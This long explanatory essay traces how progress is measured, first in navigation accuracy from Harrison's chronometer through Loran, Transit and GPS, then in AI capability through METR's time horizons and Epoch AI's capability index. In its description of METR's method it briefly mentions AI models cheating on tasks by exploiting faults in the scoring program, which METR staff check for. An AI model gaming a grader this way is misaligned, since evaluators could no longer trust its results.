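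In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree. The Earth turns that far in two minutes, so on a six-week voyage a clock could meet the standard only if its unexpected drift averaged less than three seconds a day. The clockmaker John Harrison built such a clock, a large watch now called H4. Nine days into its first trial, in 1761, the ship's positions according to dead reckoning and H4 differed by about 140 kilometres. According to Adam Smith, Esq. (2013), the captain reluctantly trusted the watch, and land appeared the next morning where Harrison's calculation had predicted.

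When the ship reached Jamaica, the reported error was only 5.1 seconds, or 1.25 nautical miles. That is more precise than anyone could have known at the time. Ocean Navigator notes that a chart of 1762 showed Jamaica's Port Royal 15 minutes of longitude from its true position, equivalent to 60 seconds on the clock. The second trial, to Barbados in 1764, gives a more believable figure. The Naval Historical Society of Australia puts the error at 38.4 seconds after seven weeks, or 9.6 nautical miles. Even then, H4 did badly in ten months of further tests at Greenwich, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*

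The rival method used the Moon as a clock. The Moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so a navigator could measure the angle between it and a star and look up the Greenwich time in a table. But the Earth turns about 30 times as fast as that, so any error in the measured angle became an error about 30 times as large in longitude. *A (not so) brief history of lunar distances* (de Grijs, 2020) quotes the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne's 1765 report that his results were always within one degree, or 60 nautical miles at the equator. The calculations could take four hours, and the method needed a clear sky. Navigators still used it for decades because chronometers were expensive.

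By the 1920s ships could check their chronometers against radio time signals, which left the sextant as the main source of error. A mistake of one minute of arc in measuring a star's height moves the calculated position by a nautical mile, however good the clock. On James Cook's voyage of 1768–71, he and his astronomer often differed by at least that much when they took the same measurement.

### Loran and Transit

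With radio, navigators no longer needed a clear sky to find their position. Loran, which the United States developed during the Second World War, used pairs of stations on shore. A ship's receiver measured the difference in arrival time between the pulses from the two stations in a pair. All the places with the same time difference lie on a curve. A second pair of stations gives another curve, and the ship is where the two cross.

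A Loran operator lined up pulses from two stations by eye on a screen and could be wrong by half a millionth of a second, in which time radio waves travel about 150 metres. The receiver's position relative to the stations could magnify this error. *Worldwide Radionavigation Systems* (Federhen, 1993) describes a chart on which the same difference in timing corresponded to one nautical mile between the stations and eight on the far side of either one. Over wartime Europe, with signals that bounced off the upper atmosphere, Loran was accurate to one or two nautical miles, about as accurate as a good observer with a sextant on a clear night.

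Loran-C, which entered service around 1960, reduced the error to between 185 and 460 metres. Its receivers compared individual radio waves within each pulse instead of the pulse's overall outline. If a receiver matched the wrong wave, the result was off by 1.6 nautical miles, so engineers shaped the pulse to make the right wave easy to identify.

The first satellite navigation system, Transit, grew out of the tracking of Sputnik in 1957. Two physicists at Johns Hopkins University worked out Sputnik's orbit from the changing frequency of its radio signal, which is higher when a satellite approaches and lower when it moves away. They and their colleagues realised that a navigator could do the reverse and use a known orbit to find an unknown position. The US Navy wanted fixes accurate to 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) for its missile submarines. *An Overview of Transit Development* (Danchik,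 1998) reports that this accuracy was possible by 1964.

Transit's error later fell to about 25 metres. Much of the gain came from better knowledge of the Earth. By tracking the satellites, analysts improved their model of the Earth's gravity, which let them predict the orbits more accurately. They also learned to allow for the drag of the thin upper atmosphere. Transit's designers had planned for such advances, so the improvements did not require new hardware. The satellites also showed that maps had placed Hawaii a kilometre from its true position.

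A moving ship's fix was often off by more than 25 metres. In Federhen's example, an unnoticed current of one knot shifts the fix by up to a quarter of a nautical mile. The ship also had to wait for a satellite to pass, usually for half an hour or more and occasionally for five hours.

### How GPS finds a position

A GPS receiver measures its distance from satellites by timing their radio signals. At least 24 satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth, and each broadcasts its position and the time from an atomic clock. The signal takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the ground. Since radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, a timing error of ten billionths puts the distance off by about three metres.

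A cheap receiver has no atomic clock, so it treats its own clock error as something else to work out. For each satellite:

measured distance = √((X - x)² + (Y - y)² + (Z - z)²) + c × b

X, Y and Z are the satellite's coordinates, x, y and z are the receiver's, c is the speed of light, and b is the receiver's clock error. The four unknowns are x, y, z and b, so the receiver needs four satellites. If its clock is a millionth of a second fast, every distance comes out 300 metres too long. The receiver finds the one clock correction that makes all four distances meet at a single point.

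Satellite clocks drift too. Federhen reports that a test satellite launched in 1977 carried clocks accurate to two parts in ten trillion per day. The daily error is about 17 billionths of a second, or five metres of distance, so ground stations have to keep sending corrections. H4 drifted about 0.8 seconds a day on the way to Barbados, roughly 45 million times as much.

Navigation improved far less than its clocks did, so clock accuracy is a misleading measure of its progress. A clock error of one second puts a navigator who uses the sun off by about 460 metres, the distance the Earth's surface turns at the equator in that time, but it puts a GPS receiver off by 300,000 kilometres. A day of drift therefore caused about 360 metres of error with H4 and five metres with the 1977 clock, a 70-fold improvement in position from a 45-million-fold improvement in clocks.

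### The end of Selective Availability

Until 2000 the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a policy called Selective Availability. It varied the satellites' clocks and orbit data in a way that only authorised receivers could undo. The table shows a National Academies error budget for the mid-1990s, in metres.

| Source of error | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0.0 |
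| Atmosphere | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Satellite clocks and orbits | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Receiver noise | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Combined error in distance | 25.3 | 4.1 |
| Horizontal position error, about 95% of the time | 101 | 16 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest one affects the total most. The budget then doubles the result to allow for the satellites' positions in the sky, and doubles it again to cover about 95% of fixes. Eliminating the atmospheric error would have cut the civilian figure only from 101 metres to 97, while removing Selective Availability would have cut it to 32.

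President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, in May 2000. In *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, the US government predicted that civilian errors would fall from within 100 metres to within 20. This fivefold gain required no new satellites or receivers. A forecaster extrapolating from civilian accuracy in the 1990s would have missed it because the cause was a political decision.

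Progress since then has been gradual. The government's *GPS Accuracy* gives the average error in the distance signal as 1.6 metres in 2001 and 0.9 metres in 2009, a fall of about 7% a year. At that rate, another fivefold gain would take 22 years. On one day in April 2021, the signal error was 0.643 metres or less 95% of the time.

Users gained much less from the improved signal. High-quality receivers run by the US aviation regulator were accurate to within 2.199 metres horizontally 95% of the time in early 2011, and to within 2.168 metres in spring 2016. The signal is only one source of error. If it contributes one metre and everything else contributes three, the combined error is 3.16 metres, and halving the signal error reduces the total only to 3.04 metres.

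### Corrections and centimetres

Correction services remove errors that nearby receivers share. A receiver at a precisely surveyed point compares its GPS position with its true one and broadcasts the difference, which other receivers in the area subtract. These corrections also cancelled most of the effect of Selective Availability. Federhen put the accuracy of corrected GPS at one metre or better in 1993, when military users without corrections had an error of about 21 metres.

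To fix its position to within centimetres, a receiver has to measure the radio wave itself. The civilian signal carries a code, and the signal travels about 300 metres in the millionth of a second that each digit lasts. The wave carrying the code is 19 centimetres long. A receiver that can locate its place in either pattern to within 1% can therefore measure to about three metres using the code, or two millimetres using the wave. To use the wave, it must also work out how many whole waves lie between it and the satellite, much as a Loran-C receiver had to pick the right wave. With this method and corrections for the remaining errors, users can get fixes within a few centimetres in real time.

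### The shape of the record

The table follows navigation without local corrections. The figures for 1945 and 1960 are midpoints of the ranges given above.

| Year | Method | Error | Average change in error per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1764 | H4, after seven weeks | 18 km | – |
| 1945 | Loran, reflected signals | 2.8 km | -1% |
| 1960 | Loran-C | 320 m | -13% |
| 1964 | Transit, original target | 185 m | -13% |
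| 1990 | Transit | 25 m | -7% |
| 1995 | Civilian GPS, degraded signal | 100 m | +32% |
| 2000 | Civilian GPS, full signal | 20 m | -28% |
| 2011 | Civilian GPS, high-quality receiver | 2.2 m | -18% |
| 2016 | Civilian GPS, high-quality receiver | 2.2 m | -0.3% |

The rates are rough because the error figures include a result from a single voyage, a design target and a cautious government forecast. If the 1964 figure is wrong by a factor of two, the change in error between 1960 and 1964 could be anything from a fall of 27% a year to a rise of 3.5% a year. The improvement between 2000 and 2011 is probably overstated, because the 20-metre forecast covered ordinary users and the later measurements came from very good receivers.

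Even so, the record clearly does not follow one exponential. The error fell by an average of 3.5% a year from 1764 to 2016. At a steady 3.5%, it would have been about 28 metres by 1945, but Loran's error was 100 times as large. After 1945 the error fell by an average of nearly 10% a year, with one large reversal and a plateau.

A series of steps fits the record better, with gradual improvement within some of the steps. Transit and the GPS signal both improved for years after they entered service, and the GPS user error then levelled off, as an S-curve would. But there are too few measurements of each method to show whether its path was S-shaped.

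Some new navigation systems also succeeded without being more accurate than the old ones, contrary to the textbook picture in which a new technology wins by outperforming its predecessor. Early Loran was about as accurate as celestial navigation, but it worked in cloud. Degraded civilian GPS was less accurate than Transit for a stationary user, but it could give a fix at any moment.

### What limits accuracy, and who needs more

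Charged particles in the upper atmosphere delay satellite signals, and the delay varies with the time of day and the activity of the sun. Because the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, a receiver that uses two frequencies can calculate it. Of the two original GPS frequencies, the lower is delayed about 1.65 times as much as the higher. If the lower-frequency signal arrives 13 billionths of a second after the other, the delay on the higher frequency is 13/0.65, or 20 billionths of a second, which adds six metres to the measured distance. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains that military receivers could make this correction at the time but ordinary civilian ones could not.

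The lower atmosphere delays both frequencies equally, so this method cannot remove its effect. Danchik puts the resulting error at about 2.3 metres when a satellite is overhead and 80 metres when it is near the horizon. Receivers correct most of it with a model of the weather or ignore low satellites. Buildings also cause errors by blocking or reflecting signals, and better satellite clocks do not reduce these. *GPS Accuracy* gives a typical phone error of 4.9 metres under open sky, and more near buildings and trees.

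Many users stopped needing more accuracy long before navigation reached these limits. Federhen considered an error of five to ten nautical miles after an Atlantic flight more than adequate for the crossing, though not for landing. Denzler describes how engineers designing a cheap Transit receiver for merchant ships aimed for an error of less than one mile and a price below $10,000. They gave up most of Transit's accuracy to save money. For a driver, five metres is usually enough to identify the road, and a wrong address on the map causes more trouble than a small error in the measured position.

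Surveyors wanted far more accuracy. Danchik says that moving the boundary between Norwegian and Scottish waters by a foot was worth millions of dollars because of the oil beneath it. Users therefore differ in how much accuracy they want, and services accurate to centimetres can find buyers even when most phone users would notice no improvement.

### Coverage, cost and reliability

Coverage did not improve at the same pace as accuracy. By 1945 Loran reached almost a third of the Earth's surface, but the far more accurate Loran-C never covered most of Asia or the southern hemisphere. Omega, a radio system completed in about 1980, covered the whole world, but its error of 3.7 to 7.4 kilometres was larger than that of wartime Loran. Transit had provided much more accurate positions worldwide since 1964, but only when a satellite passed. GPS was the first of these systems to combine high accuracy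 with continuous worldwide coverage.

Receivers did not always get cheaper as navigation became more accurate. The price of a Transit receiver eventually fell to about $1,000, but a GPS receiver for a boat or aircraft still cost at least $2,000 in 1993, which made many Loran users reluctant to switch.

Satellites abruptly became more reliable. The first operational Transit satellites from a Navy factory lasted a few weeks at most. Johns Hopkins engineers rebuilt the next few, which worked for 7 to 11 months. After they fixed a fault in the solar panels, later satellites lasted more than 14 years on average. The Navy had ordered so many replacements that it had to store the spares.

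GPS is less reliable than Loran-C in one respect, because it is easier to jam. Its signals reach the ground about 80 times weaker than the background noise in a receiver, which can detect them only because it has a copy of the code they carry. Federhen calculated that a transmitter of 6 to 80 watts could jam GPS from 50 kilometres away. Jamming Loran-C from 200 miles would take at least 200,000 watts.

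## How GPS was taken up

John Harrison's H4 chronometer kept good time at sea in the 1760s, but the Royal Navy did not routinely supply chronometers to its captains until the 1820s. *'A Place for Managing Government Chronometers'* (Ishibashi, 2013) reports that naval ships carried them on only 28 voyages between 1770 and 1800. The number stayed below 20 a year until 1815 and passed 100 in 1831.

The main obstacle was price. In 1821 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, offered £300 for the best chronometer in an annual trial and £200 for the second best. Few officers could afford these prices. In 1803 one captain complained that some merchant ships navigated far better than the navy. Watchmakers also worked slowly. Arnold's, which had made over 70% of the navy's chronometers by 1821, produced about 12 a year in the 1820s. In the 1830s it raised output to 60 a year and charged more competitive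 prices.

The navy owned about 30 chronometers in 1809 and 356 in 1835. The official in charge left two figures for 1821: 90 in a letter and 140 in his list. If 90 is right, the stock grew by a steady 10% a year; if 140 is, growth halved after 1821, from 14% a year to 7%. Either way, the navy took about sixty years to adopt a device that its captains had valued since Cook's voyages in the 1770s.

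### From approval to full operation

Brooks wrote that the GPS programme was nearly cancelled repeatedly in the 1980s, and that the US military accepted it only after the Gulf War of 1991 and several later successes. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research organisation RAND for the White House, is a good source for checking these claims.

The Department of Defense wanted GPS to aim weapons and replace a growing assortment of navigation systems. In August 1973 its review board rejected the first proposal, which was essentially the Air Force's own design, because the other services had different needs. The programme's director, Colonel Brad Parkinson, negotiated a compromise that combined the Air Force's signals with orbits based on a Navy design. The board approved the compromise in December, and the first purpose-built GPS satellite went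 into orbit in February 1978.

In 1979 the Office of the Secretary of Defense cut the GPS programme's funding for 1981–86 by about 30%. Managers reduced the planned constellation from 24 satellites to 18 and dropped plans for a limited early service in 1981. From 1980 to 1982 the programme lost all its funding, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense had to restore it. No single branch of the military wanted to pay for a system that all of them would use, and funding was harder to win for a navigation aid than for a tank. Brooks is therefore right that GPS was nearly cancelled more than once, but the threats that Pace and colleagues describe all came between 1979 and 1982.

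The next long delay came from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle was the only planned launcher for the second generation of satellites, so the accident held them up by two years. The first of them went up in 1989 on an uncrewed rocket. By then the Air Force had returned to a plan for 24 satellites because a constellation of 18 did not perform well enough.

A shortage of satellites delayed civilian use of GPS more than a lack of permission did. The designers were instructed in a 1973 memo to consider civilian needs, and the Department of Defense announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. Many histories nonetheless date civilian GPS to September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House offered GPS to civil aircraft as soon as the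 system became operational, which it expected in 1988. RAND's history calls this the first US statement on civilian use, but Weeden (2025), a study of GPS policy, shows that it was not. Weeden found no sign that the statement changed the programme, but officials cited it in later disputes, so it probably helped to protect civilian access.

### The Gulf War

The military had used GPS in minor ways in earlier operations, such as locating minefields in the Persian Gulf in 1987–88. Its first major test in combat was the Gulf War of 1990–91, when 16 satellites were working. Coalition troops had to cross a desert with few roads or landmarks, and the Pentagon hurriedly bought more than 10,000 commercial receivers for them. Some soldiers taped receivers to the instrument panels of their vehicles and helicopters. About 90% of the receivers in the war were commercial models, and the government temporarily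 turned off Selective Availability so that they would work better.

Soldiers therefore accepted GPS almost as soon as they could use it, but the services that bought their equipment were slower. The services had few military receivers when the war began, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*, Congress later threatened that after 2000 it would stop production of any aircraft, ship or armoured vehicle that lacked one. The deadline suggests that legislators doubted the services would act quickly on their own, though fitting receivers to thousands of aircraft would have taken years in any case. Brooks's second claim fairly describes military procurement, but not the people who used GPS in the field.

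The government declared the civilian service operational in December 1993, five years later than the White House had expected. In 1995 the Air Force declared the system fully operational, nearly 22 years after its approval.

### Surveyors, drivers and phone users

Surveyors began using GPS before the full constellation was in place. Boundary markers do not move, so surveyors could take measurements whenever enough satellites were overhead, even at night. They became the first commercial market for GPS in 1984, the same year a government agency published draft standards for GPS surveys. Jobs that had taken weeks or months now took a fraction of the time, at a fifth to a tenth of the cost. Sales to surveyors also paid for research that led to better receivers.

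By 1993, worldwide sales of GPS equipment had reached $510 million, according to an industry survey in RAND's study. Surveying and mapping and car navigation each accounted for $100 million. Aviation, the subject of the White House's offer, accounted for $40 million, and the military for only $30 million.

Most of the early car navigation systems were in Japan. Sales there tripled from 53,000 units in 1992 to 159,000 in 1993, and by 1995 they were running at about 35,000 a month. American drivers bought far fewer, although the satellites and the degraded civilian signal were the same for both countries. Pace and colleagues give several reasons for the difference:

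- **Addresses.** Most Japanese streets have no names and the numbers do not run in order, so even taxi drivers struggled to find unfamiliar places. American addresses were easy to find on a paper map.
- **Digital maps.** Japan had them for every road. In the United States, maps with local streets covered only California and a few cities.
- **Price.** Japanese car owners were readier to pay for expensive accessories.

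Receivers got cheaper quickly. By 1995 private pilots and boat owners could buy one for about $700, and a basic consumer model cost $300. The price of car navigation hardware fell by about 30% a year. In 2013 the European GNSS Agency (GSA), which promoted satellite navigation, valued the positioning chips in a smartphone at about 1% of the phone's price, or $3 in a $300 phone. A chip is only part of a receiver, but a phone already has the screen, battery and processor that made a separate receiver expensive.

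The American industry foresaw GPS in phones as early as 1995, but in 2006 only 5% of the phones and other portable devices in use had satellite positioning, according to GSA's *GNSS Market Report* (2013). The share reached 20% in 2012. Annual shipments of such devices rose from 150 million to 800 million in five years, or about 40% a year. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, which let outside developers write location apps for the iPhone, and Google added spoken turn-by-turn directions to its Android phones in 2009. Phones then took customers from dedicated car navigation units, whose sales fell while the number of people using satellite navigation was still rising.

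### How much of the delay was waiting

Several obstacles held GPS back, at different times and for different people.

| Obstacle | Main period | Who had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Budget disputes | 1979–82 | Everyone, because they delayed the satellites |
| Too few satellites | Until 1993 | Anyone who needed a position at any moment |
| Degraded civilian signal | 1990–2000, except during the Gulf War | Civilians without a correction service |
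| Expensive receivers | Until the late 1990s | Drivers, hikers and owners of small boats |
| Missing digital maps | Mid-1990s | American drivers |
| Few phones with GPS and useful apps | Until about 2008 | Most of today's users |

The effect of the degraded signal is the most disputed. Weeden argues that the 1996 policy, which promised to end the degradation and promote GPS as a world standard, probably had a bigger commercial effect than any other space policy decision. Pace and colleagues had concluded in 1995 that falling prices mattered much more to the market than accuracy. Japan's car navigation boom supports them, since it happened while the signal was degraded. But errors of up to 100 metres can put a car on the wrong street, so the better signal after 2000 must have made navigation more useful in cities. As Weeden acknowledges, the change coincided with a boom in information technology,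 which makes its separate effect hard to measure.

Export rules also mattered. Until 1991, most American GPS receivers needed an individual licence for export, and manufacturers feared losing customers to foreign competitors with fewer restrictions. After the government relaxed the rules, manufacturers could ship about 80% of their exports without an individual licence. By the mid-1990s, exports made up nearly half of their sales.

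GPS took 34 years to go from its first satellite in 1978 to about 2 billion devices in 2012. The constellation was incomplete for nearly 16 of those years, so almost half the delay passed before most people could rely on GPS. Once a suitable product appeared, people often adopted it quickly. Soldiers did so within months and Japanese drivers within a few years. Like the southern farmers in Griliches's study of hybrid corn, they had been waiting for a version that suited them.

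The 15 years between the complete constellation and the App Store should count as part of the uptake of GPS. A technology usually needs supporting products, such as maps and cheap components, before most people can benefit from it, and building them is a large part of how it spreads. Excluding those 15 years as waiting would leave only about four years of slow uptake. If forecasters subtract every such delay, no technology will ever look slow. Subtracting delays helps explain why people did not buy GPS in 1985, but it would not have helped anyone then predict when billions of people would use it, unless they could also predict the smartphone.

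Soon after RAND's study, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the commercial GPS market had grown faster than anyone had predicted.

### Whether the number of devices is levelling off

The European Union Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA) and its predecessor, GSA, have regularly estimated how many satellite navigation devices are in use worldwide. Their figures include devices that use Russian, European or Chinese satellites, as many modern phones do alongside GPS. GSA's 2013 report put the total at just over 2 billion. The next edition gave 3.6 billion, according to the European Space Agency. Two figures for 2017 come from the same edition. EUSPA's *2017 GNSS Market Report looks at latest trends shaping Location Based Services* gives 5.8 billion, while the foreword to GSA's *GNSS Market Report* (2017) gives 5 billion. EUSPA's estimate for 2021 was 6.5 billion, as GPS World reported,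 and its latest report gives 5.8 billion for 2024.

| Year | Devices in use (billions) | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 2 | – |
| 2014 | 3.6 | 34% |
| 2017 | 5.8 | 17% |
| 2021 | 6.5 | 3% |
| 2024 | 5.8 | -4% |

An S-curve fits these figures far better than an exponential. If growth had continued at 34% a year, there would have been about 68 billion devices in 2024, or eight for every person on Earth. The first three growth rates in the table fall almost in a straight line as the total rises, as they would on a logistic curve. Extending that line to zero growth gives a ceiling of about 6.5 billion. But if the true figure for 2017 was 5 billion, growth slowed more gradually, and a line through the last two positive rates gives a ceiling of nearly 8 billion.

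The apparent fall in the number of devices in use since 2021 may not be real, because the estimates come from separate editions whose methods may differ. When sales are steady, the number in use roughly equals annual shipments multiplied by the average life of a device. Shipments were 1.8 billion in 2021, which implies an average life of 3.6 years. New Space Economy's *What Does the EU Space Market Report 2026 Reveal About the Downstream Space Economy?* (2026) gives shipments of 1.75 billion in 2024, which implies 3.3 years. A small change in the assumed life of a phone could account for most of the fall.

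Shipments are better evidence of a slowdown than the number of devices in use, because they don't depend on guesses about when people throw their phones away. Shipments grew rapidly in the years before 2012, but were 1.8 billion in 2021, 1.6 billion in 2023 and 1.75 billion in 2024. EUSPA (2024) also lowered its forecast of devices in use because the mass market was maturing.

EUSPA still expects growth to resume, with shipments of over 2.4 billion a year and almost 10 billion devices in use by 2034. Those figures imply that devices last about 4.2 years. If they lasted 3.3 years, shipments of 2.4 billion a year would support only about 8 billion devices. People may well keep their phones longer, but part of the forecast growth would then come from slower replacement rather than new users.

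The agencies' forecasts have been both too low and too high. In 2012 GSA forecast 1.1 billion units by 2020, according to Inside GNSS's *GSA Issues Second GNSS Market Report*. That presumably meant annual shipments, which turned out to be far higher. In 2017 it expected 8 billion devices in use by 2020, but there were only 6.5 billion in 2021. The current plateau could end if many more people buy watches, cars and other devices with their own receivers. A person can own several such devices, so the ceiling depends on which products manufacturers find worth equipping with a receiver.

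### Economic benefits

The benefits of GPS came even later than the devices. In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) estimated that GPS was worth $1.4 trillion to ten American industries, including farming, finance and telecommunications, between 1984 and 2017. About 90% of that came after 2010, according to RTI International, the research institute that carried out the study. The researchers interviewed nearly 200 experts, questioned surveyors and smartphone users, and combined the answers with economic models.

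That works out at about $5 billion a year up to 2010 and $180 billion a year from 2011 to 2017. Steady exponential growth could produce the same split, so the figure alone does not show that there was a sudden take-off in 2010. If the annual benefit had grown by 39% every year since 1984, the last seven years would also have accounted for 90% of the total.

The rapid spread of phones with GPS does suggest a change around then, but phones cannot explain all of the benefit. Weeden thinks the most valuable part of GPS is probably its time signal, which telephone networks, banks and power companies use to synchronise their equipment. This use started early and out of public view. By 1995 AT&T was already using GPS time to synchronise its American telephone network.

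The estimate is rough, as O'Connor and colleagues warned, and it depends on what would have happened without GPS. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, notes in a commentary (RNTF) that the study assumed engineers would have kept improving Loran and other alternatives. The added value of GPS is therefore smaller than the value of everything people do with it. Dependence on GPS also has drawbacks. Weeden cites a 2024 report that false GPS signals and other interference, mostly near war zones, were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day.

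The effect of satellite navigation may keep growing after the number of devices levels off. In 2024 EUSPA forecast that annual revenue from devices would grow by 5.5% a year, from about €70 billion in 2023 to almost €120 billion in 2033. It forecast that revenue from the services that use them would grow by 9% a year, from €190 billion to more than €460 billion. Revenue is only a loose guide to effect, however, because a driver who avoids a traffic jam with a free map saves time without adding to revenue.

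## AI capability since 2019

AI performance has no unit as obvious as the metres used to measure a navigation system's error. The same model may be excellent at programming and poor at choosing what to work on. Researchers have mostly relied on two substitutes. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans, and the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before, but critics doubt that either is a good indicator of how well AI does ordinary work.

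### From success rates to a time horizon

To measure how long a task takes, METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earn extra for speed or success, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, because one very slow person raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average. If three people finish in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is 40 minutes and the ordinary average is 47. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had to use an expert's figure instead of measured times for 29% of its 228 tasks.

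Each AI model then attempts every task six times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and METR staff check suspicious successes for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

Next, METR fits a curve that links a model's chance of success, p, to the length of the task in minutes, t:

log(p / (1 - p)) = α - β × log2(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. α is its value for a one-minute task, and β is how much it falls each time the task doubles in length. When the chance of success is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is:

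h = 2^(α/β)

Suppose the fit for some model gives α = 3.54 and β = 0.6. Its time horizon is then about one hour, and its chances on other tasks are:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

This model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is only 12 minutes.

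A one-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour. METR notes that AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The model's success rate averages about 50% on tasks of that length, but it varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out.

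### How fast time horizons have grown

The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. The estimates for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
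| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

For the revision, METR increased its tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time depends on both the tasks and the starting year:

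| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the 2019 row combines new estimates with old ones. On both sets of tasks, growth looks faster when the record starts later, which would be consistent with progress having sped up. The recent trend is steeper on the new tasks partly because the estimates for individual models changed. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

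*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or tenfold growth a year. This is about half the original doubling time of seven months, but longer than the 89 days that METR had already found for models since 2024, so these reports do not show that growth kept speeding up during 2026.

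METR's latest figure of up to 27 hours, measured on new and harder tasks, is lower than growth from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would predict. At a doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours in early February would have become about 75 hours by late November. But the range for Opus 4.6 was very wide. If its true horizon was near the bottom of that range, at 5.3 hours, the same growth would give 33 hours, fairly close to 27. The new tasks may also be harder for AI than older tasks of the same length.

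Cotra's forecasts show how misleading a single estimate can be. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The result for Opus 4.6 came weeks later, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median, although that forecast was about the older tasks.

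### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Almost all of METR's tasks involve software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a wider range of tests, none of which could cover the whole period alone. Epoch AI links the tests through models scored on several of them, much as an examiner can compare two exams if some students take both.

The method comes from item-response theory, the statistics of exam marking. For an index of mathematics tests in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

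p = 1 / (1 + exp(-a × (θ - b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI applies the same idea to scores on whole tests. Suppose one test has a difficulty of 120 and another has a difficulty of 150, and a is 0.1 for both. Four models would then score as follows:

| Model's ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
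|---|---|---|
| 110 | 27% | 2% |
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

The two best models get nearly the same score on the easier test but clearly different scores on the harder one. In practice Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it uses a computer to search for the model abilities and test difficulties that would best reproduce them. The size of a point is arbitrary. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to make that index comparable with the ECI.

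As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the ECI can combine many tests because it does not tie ability to an outside quantity, such as the time humans take to do a task, but this also makes its scores harder to interpret. Few people could guess what a 20-point gain would let a model do.

A straight line on the ECI also represents exponential growth in the odds of a correct answer. In the example, every ten points multiply those odds by 2.7, so points work like the logarithm of a time horizon. The same progress could therefore look linear when plotted in ECI points and exponential when plotted in hours.

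In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody can establish that AI capability in general is improving exponentially. That would require a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature, and no such scale exists for AI. The same objection applies to claims that AI progress is slowing. Forecasters can still say which shape a particular measure follows, and their case is stronger when measures built in different ways change course at the same time.

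### The acceleration since 2024

Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. Nagy and colleagues used similar hindcasting for costs.

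On every measure except WeirdML, progress had clearly accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate. None of the eight curves tested levelled off at a ceiling, so the test does not compare exponentials with S-curves.

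When developers introduced reasoning models, they let models write out their reasoning and use more computing power while answering. They also relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much programming. Tests in those subjects dominate all three measures that accelerated, so the measures are not independent evidence about AI as a whole.

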